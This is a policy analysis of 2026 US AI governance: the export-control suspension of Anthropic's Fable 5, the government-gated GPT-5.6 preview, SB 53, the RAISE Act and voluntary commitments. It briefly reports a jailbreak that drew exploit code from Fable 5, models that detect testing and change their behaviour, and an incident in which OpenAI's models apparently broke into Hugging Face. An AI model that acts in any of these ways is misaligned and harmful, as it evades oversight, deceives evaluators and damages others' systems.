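Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they can still use powers that Congress gave them in other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

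### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

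At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter or needed to.

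Lawyers disagree about whether the department had this power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework plausible on its face, because export law covers technology as well as goods and treats giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's code or parameters, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released its technology to that person. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreigners from every country.

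The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said this had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

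Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, several of them much less capable, could produce the same demonstration. The company ran this test in its own defence, but the evidence is specific, and the government is not known to have published anything comparable. Kessler told Congress that the department had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

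On 26 June, the department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about serious bypasses of those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared industry standard. Steptoe describes similar commitments as conditions of Fable 5's return. Anthropic presents its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had favoured government testing for years. But it made them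 after 18 days without its best product, and before officials had finished the framework for voluntary testing.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public in late June, but two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, asked the company to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time US officials had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had sent Anthropic the letter, discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

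OpenAI complied on 26 June and gave the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman went further in a memo to employees, saying the government was approving access for each customer, according to Quartz (2026). The list of companies was not public, and others had no way to apply. OpenAI said this process should not become the "long-term default", but that accepting it was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

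CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

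What happened to Anthropic may not be why OpenAI complied. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before the June letter. Companies also release models in stages for their own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. But OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred a broad release, so the request did affect how it released the model.

### A finished framework that few people have read

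The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it with staff from large technology companies. Three people familiar with the policy said it exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

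The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out. One question was whether a developer in the framework may still share its models with foreign governments. The answer affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

Little public information shows whether later models went through the process. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A phased rollout would fit the framework, but OpenAI could have chosen one without being asked. Unless the government or the companies disclose more, outsiders can't tell whether the framework has changed how companies release their models.

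### How an export power backs up a request

Export-control law governs who may receive American technology. It does not require a developer to let the government test a model or to choose its first customers from an approved list. Officials can still use it to pressure a developer that declines to do either.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI had already complied by then, so the remark can't explain its decision, but it may influence later developers.

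The export power is an effective threat partly because the department can act within a day, without public comment or another agency's agreement. A ban on foreign users becomes a ban on all users if the company can't tell which users are foreign. The department also decides when to lift the controls. Even a company with a good argument that the letter is unlawful loses customers while it makes that argument.

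By a rough calculation, a developer can save money by complying with a request even if it thinks retaliation is unlikely. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, and Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18. Suppose a developer expects a similar delay if it complies, and a similar ban if it refuses and officials retaliate. If a day of delay cost as much as a day of a ban, complying would save money only if the developer thought the chance of a ban was above 13/18, or 72 percent. But a ban usually costs more per day, because customers who have built products on the model suddenly lose it. If we assume it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to 13/(3 × 18), or about 24 percent. A developer that also worries about its next release would comply at an even lower chance.

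Drug companies follow the Food and Drug Administration's guidance largely because they need its approval. Frontier developers do not need approval to release a model, but they now know that officials can force one off the market afterwards. This can give a company about to launch a product much the same reason to follow voluntary guidance.

The Pentagon had tried a similar tactic on Anthropic in February, in a dispute about contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of its models by 5 pm on 27 February. Anthropic would not allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth warned that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger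 to national security. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which would treat the company as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. The company sued, and on 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. A narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was then still pending in Washington, according to Fortune (2026). The August ruling is encouraging for a developer that wants to refuse a request, but it came six months after the Pentagon acted, while OpenAI's preview was over in two weeks.

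### The law on informal coercion

US courts have dealt with officials who use threats in place of formal orders, mostly in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The police also received the lists, and an officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the listed publications.

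The commission argued that it had only given advice that distributors were free to ignore. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It held that the commission had set up a system of informal censorship without the safeguards of a criminal trial.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is closer to the AI cases because the official relied on an unrelated legal power. After a 2018 school shooting, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, wanted insurers to stop working with the NRA, the gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's cut its ties with gun groups. She also issued guidance letters encouraging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of such ties.

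All nine justices held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce others in order to suppress its views. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, the Court looked at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The NRA's victory had limited practical value because an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

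A developer could make a fair case that those factors show coercion. The Commerce Department had power over OpenAI's exports and had used the same power against a competitor two weeks earlier. Kessler later spoke openly of consequences. The wording of the request to OpenAI is less clear because officials made it in private. OpenAI also described its decision as a practical step towards a wider release.

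A developer that proved coercion could still lose, because *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The government would also argue that it wanted to prevent cyberattacks, regardless of the views the model or its developer expressed. Anthropic had stronger evidence in its case against the Pentagon, because officials had publicly attacked the company for its opinions.

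A developer whose claim does not depend on speech would have difficulty suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Act's provisions on public comment and court review. The developer could still argue that the department had acted entirely outside its powers, but that is harder to prove than an ordinary legal error. The developer could not sue under section 3(c) of the executive order, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

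No court is known to have ruled on the June letter or the GPT-5.6 request. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June to have the letter cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and OpenAI got its public launch within two weeks. Short restrictions are hard to test in court because they tend to end before a judge can rule.

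### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them first and when the public can have them. Conner contends that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and warns that a president could secretly favour political allies. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude its Democratic counterpart.

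Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that the request to OpenAI showed the government was changing its policy towards the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. According to Steptoe, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the June letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" and called it "simply cartoonish".

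The administration replies that permission was never required. This is legally correct for GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have released the model on 26 June without breaking any rule, whereas a drug company that sells an unapproved drug commits an offence. The claim is incorrect for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on them for foreign users.

Licensing is an imprecise word for what happened to OpenAI. A real licensing system has published criteria, a decision that an applicant can challenge, and usually a deadline. OpenAI had none of these. The arrangement was legally less binding than a licence, but in some ways it gave the company less protection. The critics' argument therefore depends on whether a developer can refuse a request without being punished. No developer has openly refused one for a new model since June, so the answer is unknown, but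 Kessler's remark suggests that officials want developers to doubt that they can.

### Security and competition

Officials have a serious reason to review these models before release. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them helps attackers as well as defenders. If trusted partners get it first, they can fix some flaws before attackers find them. Axios's source said the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. If officials wait until after release, they may have to choose between accepting the risk and cutting off hundreds of millions of users.

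Many critics of the June letter accept some of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessors find its risks unacceptable. Anthropic wants a law that sets a transparent process and applies equally to all frontier developers. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government used emergency export controls and private pressure because it lacked a standard process and proportionate remedies.

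The security case for pre-release review is therefore stronger than the one for the June letter. If older models could do what Fable 5 did for the Amazon researchers, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government can now shut down an American lab whenever someone finds one.

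Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic but objected to the wider policy on different grounds. After the request to OpenAI, he wrote that Trump's strategy for winning the AI race had been to favour innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If that is right, holding back an American model protects people less, because attackers can use a Chinese one. But Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August that open models, including Chinese ones, did not yet match the top American products.

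A two-week delay is unlikely to decide a technological race by itself. Uncertainty could hurt companies more, because they must plan launches and sign contracts without knowing whether officials will ask them to wait. One investor told Axios that markets might value AI companies less if the government controls when they can sell their best products. Clear rules would reduce that harm even if the review took just as long. But Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

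### Who gets to see the criteria

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy protects the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Officials had shown the text in advance to selected technology companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

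A large company that has read the review procedure can plan a launch around it. It can also afford to keep staff in Washington during testing, as OpenAI did. A start-up with a closed model near the threshold may not know whom to contact, how long a review takes or what happens if it releases the model without one. Developers of open models are at less of a disadvantage if the framework exempts them, but they have to rely on anonymous sources to know whether it does.

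The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A published test could show attackers which capabilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not apply to most of the procedure. The administration could publish the steps of a review, its time limits, how officials choose trusted partners and the exemption for open models without revealing the test questions.

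## From company safety promises to state law: California and New York

California and New York have turned a voluntary promise by AI companies into law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Developers, rather than the states, write the detailed safety rules, and each state's attorney general can seek fines from a developer that breaks its own rules.

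### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

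The companies made eight promises. They would test their models for harmful behaviour before release, and ask outsiders to do the same. They would share information about risks, reward people who report flaws, and protect unreleased model weights (the parameters that make up a model) from theft. They would also help people recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

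These promises were about testing and openness. No company had to say in advance which test results would make it hold back a model. The July promises covered only new models more powerful than any then available, and companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises, and a company that broke one faced no penalty.

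In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored one point for each part of a promise that those documents showed it had kept, and zero otherwise.

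The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero. The other five averaged a little over 50 percent.

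The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly build on other firms' models and have few weights to protect. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have taken the same steps without them. But almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept many of their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to each company's business, with published evidence.

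### From testing to safety frameworks

Some companies went further than the White House had asked. Anthropic published an early safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, according to Longterm Wiki's *16 companies committed to publish frontier AI safety protocols*. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They set the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, as their deadline.

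A company that broke the Seoul promise faced little more than criticism. xAI published a draft safety framework in time for the Paris summit, but it applied only to future models. The company said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that deadline, and published a new version in August 2025. Campaigners complained, but no government could impose a penalty.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls commitments like these the "actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems". He also points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. A company may therefore run every test it promised and still misjudge a model, and better promises would not fix this.

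### How California makes a company follow its own rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

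These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights, and manages the risks of using a model internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests to run.

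Suppose a company writes in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases a model without the test. In 2024 it would have faced bad publicity. Now the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own rule. If the company had written only that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate", the attorney general would have very little to enforce.

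A company can still change its framework. It must review the document every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This may allow a company to drop the outside test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and announce the change four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the published version still applied on Tuesday, and the wording of the law does not clearly settle the point.

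SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment.

The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent, compared with a maximum of at least 3 percent under the EU's AI Act. For the largest developers, $1 million is trivial, and they have more reason to worry about bad publicity and about lawyers in other cases quoting an official finding that they broke their own safety rules.

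California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control over a model as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this indicates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might meet neither description. The following month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

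### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
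|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
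| Who can seek fines | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York has also set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration website on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). An Illinois law, SB 315, will also start in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, 2026).

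A developer usually has one safety framework for the whole country. From January, the attorneys general of California and New York will be able to read the same sentence in it and disagree about what the company promised. A cautious company will follow the stricter reading, even if only one state would insist on it.

### When federal guidance counts as compliance

SB 53 could make following federal guidance a way to comply with state law. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk and whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as California's. If a developer then tells the office that it will follow the designated federal standards, California will treat the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it meets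 those standards.

Even with this protection, a developer that chooses the federal document and then fails to meet its standards violates SB 53. Suppose CAISI published voluntary advice that companies should report serious incidents within ten days. Ignoring the advice would not break federal law. But if California designated the advice and a company opted into it, the state could fine the company for reporting on day 12, even though California's own deadline is 15 days.

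The clause covers only incident reporting, so a company can't use federal guidance to avoid publishing a safety framework. California is not known to have designated any document. The framework for voluntary model reviews under Executive Order 14409 would be a poor candidate, since it covers testing before release and the White House has not published it.

In Texas, following voluntary federal guidance can help a company defend itself under the state's AI law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 to advise organisations on how to identify, measure and manage the risks of AI systems. It added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional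 uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company accused of violating the act has a defence if it found the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the NIST supplement or another recognised framework.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which deals with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, offered a comparable defence. As passed, it protected a company that found and fixed a violation itself and otherwise followed the latest NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026 to reconsider it, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide for companies.

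These defences are safe harbours, and they help a frontier developer less than the California clause does. They apply to particular harmful uses of AI, and neither requires a company to publish or follow a plan for catastrophic risk. A company also has to show that it did what NIST suggests, which is hard because NIST wrote its framework as broad advice. That gives companies a reason to document each step, whether or not doing so makes their systems safer.

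Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST document. This avoids tying the law to an outdated text, but it lets a federal agency change the defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. If NIST revises the supplement in the same way, companies in Texas could follow the shorter version and keep their defence.

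### Enforcement in California so far

The most specific allegation under SB 53 comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year.

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. Different safeguards would apply at each tier. But OpenAI published no tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

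OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. It told Fortune that the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, which the summer's incidents had made the most urgent danger.

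OpenAI may have done the missing assessments without publishing them, and whether that would break the law depends on what it promised. Outsiders can still easily check the allegation by comparing the framework with the safety reports on each model. They could not check the 2023 commitment to protect model weights this way.

The case also shows how a voluntary norm can move from one jurisdiction to another. SB 53 does not require risk tiers or mention harmful manipulation, but the EU's code of practice calls for tiers and lists the same four risks as OpenAI's framework. OpenAI signed the code and probably wrote its framework with both California and the EU in mind. If so, California could fine OpenAI for neglecting a practice that only the voluntary EU code recommended.

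No company is known to have paid a fine under SB 53 yet. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI made deceptive statements about safety and also brings a claim of public nuisance, an old legal theory that states have used against polluters and opioid makers (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

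Neither of those claims needs SB 53, though the lawsuit may also rely on it. A state can sue a company for deceiving the public about safety even if no law required the company to say anything, so voluntary promises carried some legal risk before 2026. SB 53 makes the state's task easier because the state only has to show that the company broke its own framework, not that the broken promise misled anyone.

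Private lawyers are also using SB 53, though only the attorney general can seek its fines. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs sued under California's computer fraud law and cited SB 53 to counter the defence that OpenAI's models had acted on their own. Another California statute, AB 316, rules out that defence more directly.

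### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress can override (pre-empt) state AI laws but has failed to agree on how. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order also tied some federal broadband money to a state's approach to AI and led to a Justice Department task force for suing states, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*.

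An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass one. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, found that the White House's proposals gave little detail. By the end of September Congress was still at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". No court is known to have blocked SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

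Pre-emption would probably not end the frameworks, since several companies published them before any state required it and they are still expected under the EU code. But in the United States, only deception law would then hold companies to what they had published.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

A company's lawyers have good reason to remove any promise that the state could use against the company. Online platforms in Europe similarly dropped almost a third of their disinformation commitments before auditors began to check them. On this argument, SB 53 could leave the public with safety frameworks that companies follow fully because the frameworks require very little.

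AI companies have weakened their frameworks since 2025, but the dates only partly fit the explanation that the law led them to do so. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Newsom signed SB 53 five months later, so competition is a better explanation for these changes than the law.

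In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It did this shortly before releasing the first model the standard applied to. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, the company dropped its promise to halt training if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were good enough, and replaced it with regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals. Anthropic mainly blamed competition and the slow progress of government regulation. It had less reason to blame SB 53 because it had already separated its legal obligations from its wider policy.

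In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California while continuing to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI divided its documents in a similar way in May 2026. A company can now keep an ambitious policy that it revises whenever it likes, and a separate document that the state enforces. So rather than making its enforceable promises vaguer, a company may leave out any it isn't sure it can keep.

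OpenAI's enforceable document was more specific than SB 53 required, but other companies may learn from its experience to be less specific. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" the four risks, the Midas Project could not have found missing tiers. In February 2026 the same group had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework called for. In its defence, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were not needed in that case.

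Supporters of SB 53 reply that the law sets a minimum. A company can't drop a whole subject, as platforms did with fact-checking, because every framework has to cover thresholds, safeguards, security and the other listed topics. The company also has to publish and explain each material change. The ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about catastrophic risk outside its official framework, so moving a promise to a voluntary document does not remove all legal risk.

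This reply is convincing about undisclosed changes but much weaker about announced ones. Anthropic announced its February revision and explained it at length, which is all SB 53 would have required if the promise had been in the company's compliance framework. The law lets a company set a high threshold for danger, or lower its standards every year, as long as it says so. The attorney general can't object to such a change, though a rival, customer or journalist may.

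### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day Bonta served his subpoena, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary pledge at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

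Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
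- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The 2026 pledge goes beyond the 2023 commitments by including an outside auditor and a board committee. The 2023 commitments mentioned outside testers but no audit of a company's controls. The pledges are otherwise alike, and the new one also has no enforcement mechanism. Its one-page text leaves open who counts as independent, what an auditor may see and whether anyone will publish the results. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

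Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, two of the executives who signed the accord, called it "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, instead presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

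Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, dismissed the accord and called on Congress to act. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she told ABC News (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step towards an industry standard but thought it left important questions unanswered. Companies continue to make new pledges. In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the backers of ten "Dumfries House Principles", which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

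Congress could give the Joint Commitment legal force, and the text says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Given the impasse, Congress is unlikely to do so soon. Deception law could apply sooner. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC or a state could sue. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* notes that the FTC has repeatedly warned companies about deceptive claims for AI. But Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, so states may be more willing to act.

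Investors could also enforce parts of it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it signed, and shareholders can bring a securities lawsuit against a company that misleads them about its safety controls. The board committee is also relevant to such a lawsuit, because directors who receive an auditor's warning can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

State law is the most direct way for voluntary commitments to become binding. If a signatory writes the outside audit into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for skipping the audit, and New York should be able to do the same from January. A company can avoid this by leaving the audit out of that framework and mentioning it only in a voluntary document.

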